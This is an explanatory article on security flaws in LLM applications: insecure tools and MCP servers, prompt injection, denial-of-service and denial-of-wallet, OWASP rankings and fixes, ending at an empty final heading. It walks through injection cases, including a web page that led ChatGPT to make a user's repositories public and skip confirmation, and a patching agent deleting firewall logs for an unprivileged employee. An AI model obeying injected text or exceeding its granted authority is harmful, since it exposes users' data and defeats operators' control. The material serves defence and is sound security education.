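# Insecure plug-ins and denial-of-service attacks on generative AI services: how they work and how to defend against them

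## How tools and servers expose a language-model service

Insecure plug-ins and denial-of-service attacks are two security problems in applications built on large language models, which read text and generate a continuation of it. Both follow from ordinary design choices. Developers connect a model to outside functions so that it can look up an order or change a booking, and anyone who can influence the model's output may influence those functions too. The model also runs on accelerators, expensive chips that many users share, so an attacker who keeps the chips busy can slow the service for everyone else or raise its operating costs.

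A *tool* is a function outside the model, such as a search or a database query, that the application can run when the model generates a request for it. A *plug-in* is a package of one or more tools, often written by a third party, that developers can add to an AI application. A *denial-of-service* (DoS) attack makes a service unavailable or unusably slow for its legitimate users. It is *distributed* (DDoS) when the traffic comes from many machines. A *denial-of-wallet* attack runs up the victim's bill for metered computing, though the service may stay up.

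### The path of one request

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop has a support assistant on its website, and a customer asks it where their kettle is.

The customer's browser is the client. It sends the message to a gateway, a program that checks identity, applies limits and keeps logs. Untrusted text and untrusted traffic both enter the system here. The customer can type anything, and anyone who can reach the gateway's address can send it any number of requests of any size. The gateway has to do some work on each request before it can reject it.

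The application sits behind the gateway and is the code that the shop's developers wrote to run the exchange. It may first send the message to a safety filter, a model or program that screens inputs or outputs (many papers call it a guardrail). If the filter is a language model, it also needs accelerator time, so an attacker can overload it too.

Next the application assembles the model's input, of which the customer's sentence is only a small part. The developers' standing instructions come first, then a description of each tool, the earlier messages of the conversation and often some passages from the shop's documents. All of this becomes a single sequence of tokens, which are units of text that are often only part of a word. The application passes the sequence to an inference server, such as vLLM, which loads the model onto accelerators and answers requests. Some companies run their own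 inference server, and others pay a provider by the token to use one. The server reads the whole input (prefill), then produces the output one token at a time (decode), and holds intermediate results in accelerator memory (the KV cache) until it finishes. A long input or a long answer therefore occupies hardware that other requests are waiting for.

The model has no record of the kettle, so on its first pass it produces a request for the order-lookup tool. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the end of the sequence and sends the longer sequence back to the inference server for a second pass. That pass may produce the answer or another tool request, this time to the courier's tracking service, which leads to a third pass. When the model produces ordinary text, the application may run the filter again over the answer before the gateway returns it to the customer.

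Tool results are the second place where outside text gets in, and they are easier to overlook. An order record may include a delivery note that a customer typed months ago, and the courier's reply contains whatever the courier's staff and systems put there. A filter that screens only the customer's message misses all of this text. The extra passes also cost money. If the first pass reads 3,000 tokens and the tool request and its result add 500, the second pass reads 3,500. One short question then uses 6,500 input tokens, though the server may be able to reuse some work from the first pass.

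### What happens in a tool call

The model executes nothing. For the kettle, its output on the first pass might be this piece of structured text:

`{"tool": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order_number": "48213"}}`

Nothing happens outside the inference server until the application reads the text, finds the function with that name and calls it with the arguments given. The application makes the call using credentials that it or the tool holds, so the database receives a query from the shop's own software.

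The model can produce such requests because its training included many examples of them and because the application has placed a description of the tool in its input, covering what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The model does not see the tool's code, so a misleading description can lead to a wrong call even when the code is sound. Attackers may also be able to read the descriptions. An SC Media article produced with the security organization OWASP lists tool schemas among the hidden material that developers should assume outsiders can discover and should keep free of credentials.

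Because the application makes the call, ordinary code can always inspect a request and refuse it. Early plug-in systems often skipped this check. OWASP's *LLM07*, the entry on insecure plug-in design in its 2023 list of risks, describes plug-ins as driven by the model, with "no application control over the execution". That description fit applications that passed the model's requests straight through, but tool calling doesn't require applications to work that way.

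The arguments a tool receives don't show where they came from. The lookup function receives the number 48213 in the same form whether the customer typed it or a hostile sentence in a document led the model to produce it. OWASP's entry describes a common fault in which a plug-in treats everything from the model as the user's own request and acts on it without asking for further authorization.

### The Model Context Protocol

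At first, each application connected its tools in its own way. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. The application connects to the server, fetches a list of each tool's name, description and argument format, and copies the list into the model's input. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the application forwards the request to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.

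A tool server may be a small program on the same machine as the application, or a service that another company runs over the internet. A local server typically has the same operating-system rights as the account that started it. A remote server receives every argument the application sends it, and the application's operator can't see its code. In both cases, the server's author writes text that enters the model's input before a customer types anything, and can change that text later.

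MCP also has rules for authorization, but a server can follow the protocol fully and still be hostile or badly written. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, counts every new MCP connection as another surface that the model reads without a trust boundary. MCP is designed to make these connections easy to add, so applications can accumulate more of them than anyone has reviewed.

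### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where the model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker can type it into the chat (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, email or product review for a tool to fetch (indirect injection). In the indirect form, the user may be an innocent customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's broader definition also includes a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

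Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database language into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately so that a value can never become a command. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo told the security firm ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data through the same input, so every mitigation lowers the probability of a successful injection "without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on generative AI, said in the same article that prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection in the early days, something developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that he now regards it as unavoidable.

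Attackers can also hide instructions in images, audio and documents, Pete Pickerill of the database company Liquibase told ReversingLabs. If an assistant keeps a memory between conversations or searches a store of documents, an injection that reaches either one can affect every later conversation that draws on it, according to Invicti.

If a model without tools follows an injected instruction, it produces a bad answer that can mislead the reader. If the model has tools, it can also query a database or send a payment, so a tool's design matters even though the tool contains little code.

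### What an attacker can take

A service loses data or control through a tool. The assistant reads or changes a record that the person in the conversation has no right to access, or a badly written tool runs the attacker's code on the shop's machine. A single request may be enough, and the service can appear to run normally during the attack.

A service becomes unavailable when requests exhaust a resource they share, such as accelerator memory, places in the queue, or a database behind one of the tools. This can result from a large volume of requests or from a modest number that each cause a lot of work. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security described to ReversingLabs how one request to an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", with failed steps retried repeatedly. The effect on other customers is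 the same whether an attacker triggered this or the agent got stuck in a loop.

If the shop pays for its model by the token, or its cloud provider adds machines whenever load rises, an attack that would once have caused an outage raises the shop's bill instead. Automatic scaling keeps the service running but lets the bill grow. A hard spending cap, enforced by software outside the model so that the model's output cannot override it, protects the budget but may shut everyone out once the attacker has used up the allowance. An operator has to decide in advance whether an outage or a larger bill would be easier to bear, and a hospital will probably decide differently from a shop.

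A single attack can cause all of these harms, but they call for different defences. For example, an injected instruction might make an agent export a customer table page by page, which steals data, occupies the database and uses tokens on every page. A limit on requests per minute would only slow the theft. Narrowing the agent's database permissions would stop it, but wouldn't protect the service from a flood of long questions.

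### How OWASP has ranked these risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks. Security teams often use its Top 10 for language-model applications as a checklist, so it helps to know which entries cover plug-ins and denial of service in each edition.

OWASP's 2023 list ranked Model Denial of Service fourth and Insecure Plugin Design seventh. The plug-in entry described faults such as taking all parameters in a single text field, accepting raw SQL, and accepting configuration strings that can override the plug-in's settings. It covered plug-ins that developers write themselves, while third-party plug-ins came under the fifth entry, supply-chain vulnerabilities.

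The 2025 edition of OWASP's list no longer has separate entries for denial of service and insecure plug-ins. Denial of service became part of Unbounded Consumption, in tenth place. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the fault as an application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". It also covers denial of wallet and the copying of a model by querying it on a large scale. No single entry replaced the one on plug-ins. The closest is Excessive Agency, in sixth place, which covers the powers that a developer gives a model, including the ability to call functions. But a tool that passes the model's raw SQL to a database also fits Improper Output Handling, which covers insufficient checking of what a model generates.

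| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure plug-in design | 7 | no entry | no entry |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Insecure or improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Model denial of service, later unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The August 2026 edition moved Excessive Agency to third place and Unbounded Consumption to sixth. It was also the first to base part of the ranking on recorded incidents. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents" and gives no weighting. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. Invicti, which quotes the 2026 document at length, gives the same two numbers. Both report that the vote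 of practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, as does *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent…* (Constantin, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project kept the weight of incidents low so that one noisy year of data would not overturn the collective judgment of practitioners.

Such a ranking is most useful where the vote and the incident record agree, as they do on Excessive Agency. That agreement is decent evidence that tools with too much power cause trouble in practice. Prompt injection is harder to interpret, because on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explains that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims kept quiet, or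 if the records filed injections under the damage they led to. OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them, unless most of the defending happens outside the model.

For denial of service, the incident record is probably weaker still. Vulnerability databases collect flaws in software products, so a company whose assistant was slow for an afternoon, or whose monthly bill tripled, has little reason to file a report. The rise from tenth to sixth place is also partly due to a change in definition. By Invicti's account, the 2026 edition rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry, meaning an attacker can set off expensive computation at almost no cost. A low rank also doesn't mean a small risk. Improper Output Handling fell to last place in the same edition that widened its scope, and Advait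 Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent. The list contains no estimate of how likely a given service is to suffer any of these problems or how much it would lose. Constantin notes that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor.

The 2026 edition advises developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to arrange the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker does fool the model. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objected to ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that more gates will leave systems less capable and less able to repair their own faults. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, replied in effect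 that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Hayes's argument is stronger here, because a credential that can read only one customer's orders enforces the same limit whatever the model generates, and nobody has to predict the model's behaviour to issue it. Maccherone's objection does count against approval steps that rely on someone foreseeing each action.

### Taking an inventory

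A team needs to know what a component can reach before it can limit that reach. The table shows this for the appliance shop's assistant as its developers first built it. Customers can chat without logging in, and the shop pays for its rented model by the token. The assistant has four tools. The shop wrote three, and the fourth, `track_parcel`, comes from the courier's MCP server.

| Component | Who can send it input | What it can reach | What it can spend |
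|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Anyone on the internet | The application | Bandwidth, and at least one model pass per accepted message |
| Safety filter | Customers; the model, through its answers | Nothing beyond its own verdict | A short model run for each text |
| Model on the rented inference server | Customers; authors of tool descriptions and tool results | All four tools, through the application | Tokens, without a ceiling |
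| `search_help` | The model | Help articles and public product reviews | One search per call |
| `look_up_order` | The model | Every customer's name, address and orders | One database query per call |
| `issue_refund` | The model | The shop's account with its payment provider | Up to the full price of an order per call |
| `track_parcel` | The model | The courier's systems, outside the shop's control | The courier's fee per call |

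The running system is a better source for these cells than the design documents. The tool list that the application sends with each request shows what the model can call. The access rights of each tool's credentials show what the tool can reach, which may be much more than its code uses.

The entry "the model" in the second column is incomplete, because the model's output depends on everything in its input. Tracing each line backwards shows who else can influence that output. Anyone can post a product review, `search_help` can return that review, and the model can request a refund after reading it. A stranger who has never opened the chat therefore has a possible route to the shop's payment account. The courier also has one, through its tool description and its replies.

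Two tools that look harmless when reviewed separately can leak customer data when a model uses them together. For example, a shop's `look_up_order` tool can read every address in the database but sends nothing outside the shop, while its `track_parcel` tool sends its arguments to another company but has no access to the database. In one conversation, the model can copy customer data from the result of `look_up_order` into the arguments of `track_parcel`, which sends it to the other company.

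## Checking what the model sends to a tool

A developer who writes a tool should treat every argument the model sends as if an attacker had chosen it. Even when the user is honest, the model may have read a stranger's text, such as a product review, that influenced the argument. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in mcp-server-kubernetes, an MCP server for managing applications on clusters of machines. One of its tools returned log files, so anyone who could get text into a log could influence the model's next tool call and through it run commands on the server.

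The model sometimes cleans up a harmful value before sending it to a tool, but developers can't rely on this. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until a harmful value reaches a vulnerable function. In tests, the models often changed these values first, for example by escaping quotation marks or restoring a normal-looking number. On the context-sync server, the model altered the value for several rounds but forwarded it intact by the seventh. A developer who tries only two or three hostile prompts by hand may see only cleaned-up values and wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

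The argument format in a tool description protects the tool only if code enforces it. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) asks developers to check every call for malformed values, missing fields and excessive sizes. It also asks them to consider where the tool will use each value, since text that is harmless in a search box may be dangerous in a file path.

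### How argument flaws work

Most of these flaws are much older than language models. *MCPGuard* (2025) traces them to servers that wrap an existing program or database and pass the model's arguments straight to it.

A single free-text field is hard to check because almost any text could be valid. In an example from OWASP's 2023 entry, an attacker sends odd input to such a field, learns from the error messages which software processes it, and exploits a known flaw in that software. With separate fields of definite types, the code can check each value against its type. The tool should also keep detailed errors in its own log and return only a short, general message to the model.

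Injection occurs when a tool builds a command by joining its own text to an argument. The database or shell (the program that interprets typed commands) receives a single string and cannot distinguish the developer's text from the argument. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found this flaw in lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document search server. A crafted search term changed the condition of the SQL query, and the server returned a much larger response than usual.

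Shell injection also occurs in tools that don't appear to run commands. Hou and colleagues examined mcp-server-text-editor, whose file-viewing tool ran a shell command to list the contents of any folder whose path it received. The code checked only that the path was absolute, or started from the top of the file system, but an absolute path can still contain characters with a special meaning in a shell. The developer could have listed the folder with the programming language's own functions instead. If a tool must run another program, it can start that program directly and pass the arguments as a list, so that no shell interprets them. The code still has to check each argument, since one that begins with a hyphen may act as an option.

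A list of forbidden commands is a weak substitute for these measures. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, tested a server whose `execute_command` tool refused commands containing dangerous words. An attacker could still save a forbidden command in a script with the server's `write_file` tool and run the script with `execute_command`, because the check covered the command line but not the script's contents. With an allow-list, a tool accepts only listed inputs, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every dangerous one.

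A path traversal flaw lets an argument reach files outside the folder the tool is meant to use. Sun and colleagues found one in lanhu-mcp, which took a project number from a web address and made it part of a file path. The developers expected digits, but the code accepted any text, including the sequence that means "go up one folder". A type check on the argument would not have caught this, because the whole web address was a valid string. Accepting only digits for the project number would have been enough here. A tool that must accept real file names should resolve the full path, including any links, and then check that the result is inside the permitted folder. If it checks the text before resolving it, it can approve a path that leads outside that folder.

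When a tool fetches an address given in its arguments, an attacker can make it request pages that only the server can reach. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A common target is the metadata service, an internal address where cloud providers give temporary credentials to software running on a machine. Padilla pointed the `fetch_url` tool of a server called epwforge at that address and got a response after 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. Padilla treats the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the metadata service. The delay is the only evidence, and it suggests that the server tried to connect, but a blocked connection can also take a long time to fail.

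The fix for epwforge was an allow-list of approved sites. If a tool has to fetch arbitrary pages, its code should look up the site's network address, refuse internal ones, connect to the exact address it checked, and repeat the check after every redirect. Developers easily get this wrong. The fetch-mcp code that Hou and colleagues reproduce checks for private addresses before making the request, yet the server still has an SSRF entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. A firewall or an outgoing proxy that blocks internal addresses can stop requests that the code fails to refuse.

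Tools also mishandle the data they receive. Another server in Hou and colleagues' study, search-solodit-mcp, fetched reports from an outside site and ran part of each response as code, so whoever controlled the response could run code on the server. Using a data parser, which reads the text without executing it, removes that flaw. No equivalent fix exists for ordinary prose, such as a product review from `search_help`. The NSA advises treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step and filtering it by length and content. An application can also label the review as outside data and drop fields that the task doesn't need. These steps don't make the remaining text safe, so the next tool still has to check its own arguments.

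### Rewriting the order-lookup tool

In the kettle example, the shop's `look_up_order` tool took an order number. Suppose an earlier version instead let the model write the condition of the SQL query, so that the assistant could also answer questions such as "which of my orders haven't arrived?"

```python
def look_up_order(sql_filter):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE " + sql_filter).fetchall()
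```

In a demonstration, the model writes a condition on the customer and the delivery status, and the right orders come back. But that condition is all that separates one customer's orders from everyone else's. A condition that is true for every row returns the whole table, and a more elaborate one may read other tables that the database account can access.

The developers replace it with this version:

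```python
STATUSES = {"paid", "shipped", "delivered", "returned"}
SORT = {"newest": "ordered_on DESC", "price": "total DESC"}

def look_up_order(session, order_number=None, status=None, sort="newest"):
    if session.customer_id is None:
        raise Refused("The customer must log in first.")
    if order_number is not None and not re.fullmatch("[0-9]{5,8}", order_number):
        raise Refused("An order number has five to eight digits.")
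    if status is not None and status not in STATUSES:
        raise Refused("Unknown status.")
    if sort not in SORT:
        raise Refused("Unknown sort order.")

    where, values = "customer_id = %s", [session.customer_id]
    if order_number is not None:
        where += " AND order_number = %s"
        values.append(order_number)
    if status is not None:
        where += " AND status = %s"
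        values.append(status)

    sql = ("SELECT order_number, status, total, tracking_number "
           "FROM orders WHERE " + where +
           " ORDER BY " + SORT[sort] + " LIMIT 20")
    with db.transaction():
        db.execute("SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '2s'")
        return db.execute(sql, values).fetchall()
```

The application supplies `session` after the customer logs in. The tool description lists only the other three arguments, so the model has no field for a different customer's number. Each `%s` is a placeholder for a value in the parameterised query.

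| Change | Flaw it removes | Flexibility it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Typed fields in place of the filter | The model can't write its own conditions, and malformed values never reach the database | Customers can't search in ways that no field covers, such as by product name |
| Allow-lists for status and sort order | An argument can't name other columns or add SQL to the sorting clause | Developers must update the code when the shop adds a status |
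| Parameterised query | The database can't run a value as part of the command | Developers must write every form of the query in advance |
| Customer number from the login | A well-formed request can't return another customer's orders | Customers who haven't logged in can't look up orders, and staff need a separate tool |
| Limits of 20 rows and two seconds | One call can't export a long table or occupy the database for long | Long order histories come back incomplete, and slow but legitimate queries fail |

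The parameterised query is not enough without the other changes. Placeholders can stand for values but not for column names or sort directions, so the sort order comes from an allow-list. Parameterisation also doesn't restrict whose orders a user can request. If the developers had stopped at a typed, parameterised order number, an attacker could have collected other people's orders by trying one number after another, without injecting any SQL.

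The new query also names the columns it returns. It leaves out the address, so the model can't copy one from an order into `track_parcel`, and the delivery note, where a customer might have written instructions for the model. Without the address, the assistant can no longer tell customers where a parcel is going.

These checks can't establish what the customer wants. Injected text could still make the model look up the wrong order among the customer's own, which does little harm. Refunding the wrong order with `issue_refund` would cost money even though every argument was valid, so that tool also needs narrow permissions and perhaps the user's approval.

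### Running tool code in a sandbox

Some tools have to run code that nobody can check in advance, such as a short program the model writes to analyse a spreadsheet. An allow-list of inputs can't protect against such code, so the protection has to come from running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

The tool should start the code in a separate process or virtual machine, under an account with few rights and without the application's keys. This sandbox should have no network connection by default, which stops the code from sending data out or fetching internal pages. If the task needs the network, a proxy can limit access to named sites. A read-only file system prevents the code from altering installed programs or leaving files for the next user. Most tasks also need one writable temporary folder, which the application deletes afterwards. Limits on memory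 and time stop an endless loop from using up the machine's resources, but the timer has to run outside the sandbox, where the code can't switch it off.

Operating systems include much of what this requires. The NSA recommends AppContainers on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. Seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, while AppArmor and SELinux restrict the program's access to files and other resources.

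Virtual machines isolate code more strongly than containers, though they use more memory and start more slowly. A container gives a process its own view of the files, the network and other processes, but it uses the host's kernel. That kernel offers programs hundreds of functions, and a flaw in one that the container can use may let code escape to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel usually still needs another flaw, in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the hardware, to reach the host. The hypervisor also exposes far fewer functions to attack than the host's kernel does. Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines, cuts the startup time to a fraction of a second. Another option is gVisor, which puts a second, smaller kernel between a container and the host's.

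A restricted container is reasonable for code the shop's own developers wrote, but a virtual machine is the better default for code that a model writes at a stranger's request, especially if several customers share the hardware. Careless settings can undo the isolation of either. Code in a container can usually take over the host if the container runs in privileged mode or can send commands to the software that manages the containers. Code in a virtual machine can reach any host folder that the operator shares with it.

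Even an intact sandbox protects only what lies outside it. Sun and colleagues found an injection flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container. An attacker could use a crafted file path to run commands as root, the account with full rights in that container. The container still isolated the host, but the attacker could reach every file and login on the desktop. A sandbox would also do little for the shop's original `look_up_order`, because the tool has to connect to the database server, where the SQL runs.

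### Missing authentication in MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing MCP servers, had a severe flaw in 2025 that argument checks would not have fixed. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in Anthropic's MCP Inspector tool* explains that the program has two parts, a web page that the developer uses and a proxy that connects the page to MCP servers. The proxy can run a command on the developer's machine to start a server. Before version 0.14.1, it did so without checking that the request came from the Inspector's own page, so an attacker could reach the proxy through the developer's browser and run commands on the machine.

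The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-49596 and has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and an independent one from Oligo Security on 18 April, and the CVE entry appeared on 13 June. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads of the program a week, so many developers were exposed, though the people who use their products were not.

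*CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the Inspector's flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. This is more exact than the NSA's statement that the Inspector accepted "unverified inputs", which could suggest an injection flaw. The proxy was meant to run commands, so a well-formed command from an attacker would have passed any format check, and the proxy needed to check who sent it. Developers sometimes omit that check when a program accepts connections only from the same machine, but a web page open in the browser may also be able to send requests to local programs.

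### How common these flaws are in MCP servers

Published rates range from well below 1% of servers to 86%, mainly because the studies count different things. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, and Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, counted servers flagged by static analysers, which read code without running it and report places that look dangerous. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked a sample of such warnings by hand and used the results to correct the rates. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, an undated study for the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to find flaws and then reviewed part of the output themselves. The other studies in the table confirmed flaws by close review or testing.

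| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Static analysis | 7.2% of servers with general vulnerabilities |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 servers written in Python | Several static analysers | 86% with at least one weakness |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the public registry | Pattern matching, corrected by hand-checked samples | Command injection in 0.18%, unchecked fetching of addresses in 0.95% |
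| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 warnings from a scan of about 19,000 repositories | AI agents, then manual review | 93 exploitable flaws |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | Static analysis, then manual review | 118 flaws in 87 servers (0.6%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Static analysis, then a working attack through a model | 106 flaws |
| Padilla | 414 live servers on the internet | Test requests | 68 reportable flaws of all types |
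| Zha and colleagues | 100 servers, drawn from 10,121 | AI-assisted analysis, then reproduction in a sandbox | 124 flaws of all types |

Many scanner warnings can't be confirmed on review. When Hou and colleagues reviewed their own tool's warnings, they most often rejected one because the user's input didn't control the address the server contacted. They rejected others because the target was fixed or an earlier check made the input harmless. Kraishan found that only 7 of 42 command-injection warnings were real, which cut the estimated rate of command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. For unchecked fetching, 30 of 42 warnings were real. One person did all the labelling, so another reviewer might have found somewhat different rates. Zha and colleagues ran Semgrep, a widely used scanner, on their 100 servers and could confirm 27 of its 141 warnings, compared with 124 of the 150 from their own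 system.

Oliveira and Fiser's estimate for the whole ecosystem needs a correction. They found that about 4% of the sampled warnings were exploitable flaws and applied that share to 19,000 repositories to get roughly 770. But the 4% is a share of warnings, so it should be applied to the 15,000 or so warnings from which they drew the sample. That gives about 610 flaws, and some repositories probably contain several. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the warnings that the last AI agent discarded.

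Scanners miss flaws as well. Sun and colleagues ran two existing MCP scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had found clean. Cisco's scanner missed 73% of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones, while MCPSafetyScanner missed 64% and wrongly flagged 43%. Sun and colleagues' own system missed only 8%, but it had first found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers, so the comparison favours it.

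Even the studies that confirmed their findings report very different rates. Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 flaws in more than 15,000 repositories, while Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 in 100. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counted as a flaw. Zha and colleagues included access-control faults and counted tools that run any command they receive, whereas Sun and colleagues excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run commands. Hou and colleagues looked only for unsafe data flows and applied strict criteria before reporting a flaw. A low rate from such a study therefore doesn't mean the remaining servers are safe to connect to.

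The mix of flaws a study finds also depends on its detector. Code execution accounted for 111 of the 118 flaws Hou and colleagues reported, but SQL injection was the largest group in Oliveira and Fiser's sample, at 26%, ahead of remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%. Sun and colleagues' system didn't look for SQL injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 24 validated CVE entries and found seven command injections, five path traversals and four cases of remote code execution. Only 11 of the 24 flaws were in MCP servers. The other 13 were in the applications that connect to servers or in the development kits that programmers use to build both.

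Reviewing each tool separately can also miss flaws that depend on a sequence of tools. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such flaws in nine of their 100 servers, and none worked when they called only the last tool in the sequence. One involved a server that controls a web browser. Its tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file each did an ordinary job, but together they could send a private file from the machine to an attacker's site. The vendor at first considered the report out of scope, but changed how the server handled upload paths about two weeks later.

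## Limiting what a tool is allowed to do

A tool can check every argument and still do harm, because a well-formed request may serve someone who has no right to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: someone gets a program with broad rights to use them for a person who lacks them. This happens because the program can't reliably determine whose request it is carrying out, even when it works as designed and nobody has stolen its credentials.

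Suppose someone connects an assistant to their mailbox and asks it to summarise a web page. The application fetches the page and adds the text to the model's input. The page contains an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address, and the model outputs a request for the email tool with a valid message number and recipient. The application makes the call with the user's credential. The email service accepts it because mailbox owners may forward their own mail, so whoever wrote the page can get a bank statement from a mailbox they could not have logged in to.

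The attacker can also be the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to do so.

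These two situations need different defences. If the patching agent had acted with the employee's rights, the deletion would have failed. The same limit would not protect the mailbox owner, because the attacker wants to use the owner's rights. In both cases the attack is hard to notice because the logs record a trusted program doing something it had permission to do.

### Chat with Code

Chat with Code was a ChatGPT plug-in that worked with a user's repositories (stores of program code) on the website GitHub. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on a security blog, describes a 2023 demonstration against it. ChatGPT used WebPilot, another of the user's plug-ins, to read a web page that the researcher had prepared. Text on the page led the model to call Chat with Code, which made all of the user's private repositories public.

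The requests GitHub received were valid because the user had connected the plug-in through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user in another service without learning their password. The researcher counted 51 plug-ins with OAuth among 445 in the store, which is roughly how many could act for a user. The researcher tested only a few of them and found several vulnerable, so the post gives no overall rate of vulnerability.

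OpenAI's store rules already required plug-ins to get the user's confirmation before taking an action, but the Chat with Code plug-in didn't ask for it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests, without being asked. OpenAI removed the plug-in a few hours after the story reached the forum Hacker News. Other plug-ins remained vulnerable.

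The researcher wanted OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT itself, so that users wouldn't depend on every plug-in developer. The demonstration supports this, because the hostile page also told the model to skip confirmation. Application code that shows a confirmation dialogue before it sends the call will still show it when an attacker has persuaded the model not to ask.

Tools that only read data also need limits, so requiring confirmation only for changes is not enough. In cross-site request forgery, an older attack on websites, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, but the page usually can't read the reply. With a plug-in, the reply enters the model's input, and the model can pass it to the attacker through another tool.

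### Sign-in flaws in ChatGPT plug-ins

Salt Labs, Salt Security's research group, found flaws in how ChatGPT plug-ins connected to users' accounts. None of the flaws required prompt injection to exploit. According to SC Media, the researchers reported them to OpenAI and the plug-in developers in July and September 2023. Salt Security (2024) announced the flaws on 13 March 2024, after they had been fixed.

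ChatGPT itself had a flaw in how it installed plug-ins. When a user approves a connection through OAuth, the browser returns to the application with a code that completes the connection. To confirm that the same user started the process, the application should attach a random "state" value at the start and check for it at the end. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* reports that ChatGPT used a value an attacker could guess. TechRadar's *ChatGPT plugin flaws could have allowed hackers to take over other accounts* explains that an attacker could have installed a malicious plug-in on a victim's account by sending the victim the plug-in's approval code.

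PluginLab, a service for building plug-ins, didn't properly authenticate user accounts. The flaw affected plug-ins such as AskTheCode, which connects ChatGPT to GitHub, and could have exposed private code. Several plug-ins also didn't check the address the browser returns to after login. An attacker could put a different address in a link and collect the credentials of anyone who clicked it. The usual fix is to accept only a return address that exactly matches one registered in advance.

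PluginLab and another provider, Kesem AI, fixed their flaws, and Salt's researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Yaniv Balmas, who led the research, told TechTarget that exploitation was possible but "very theoretical". An industry analyst in the same article called redirect manipulation a well-known OAuth problem. Neither better behaviour by the model nor a confirmation dialogue in the chat would have stopped an attacker, because anyone who holds a user's GitHub credential can access GitHub directly.

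### Private code and the GitHub MCP server

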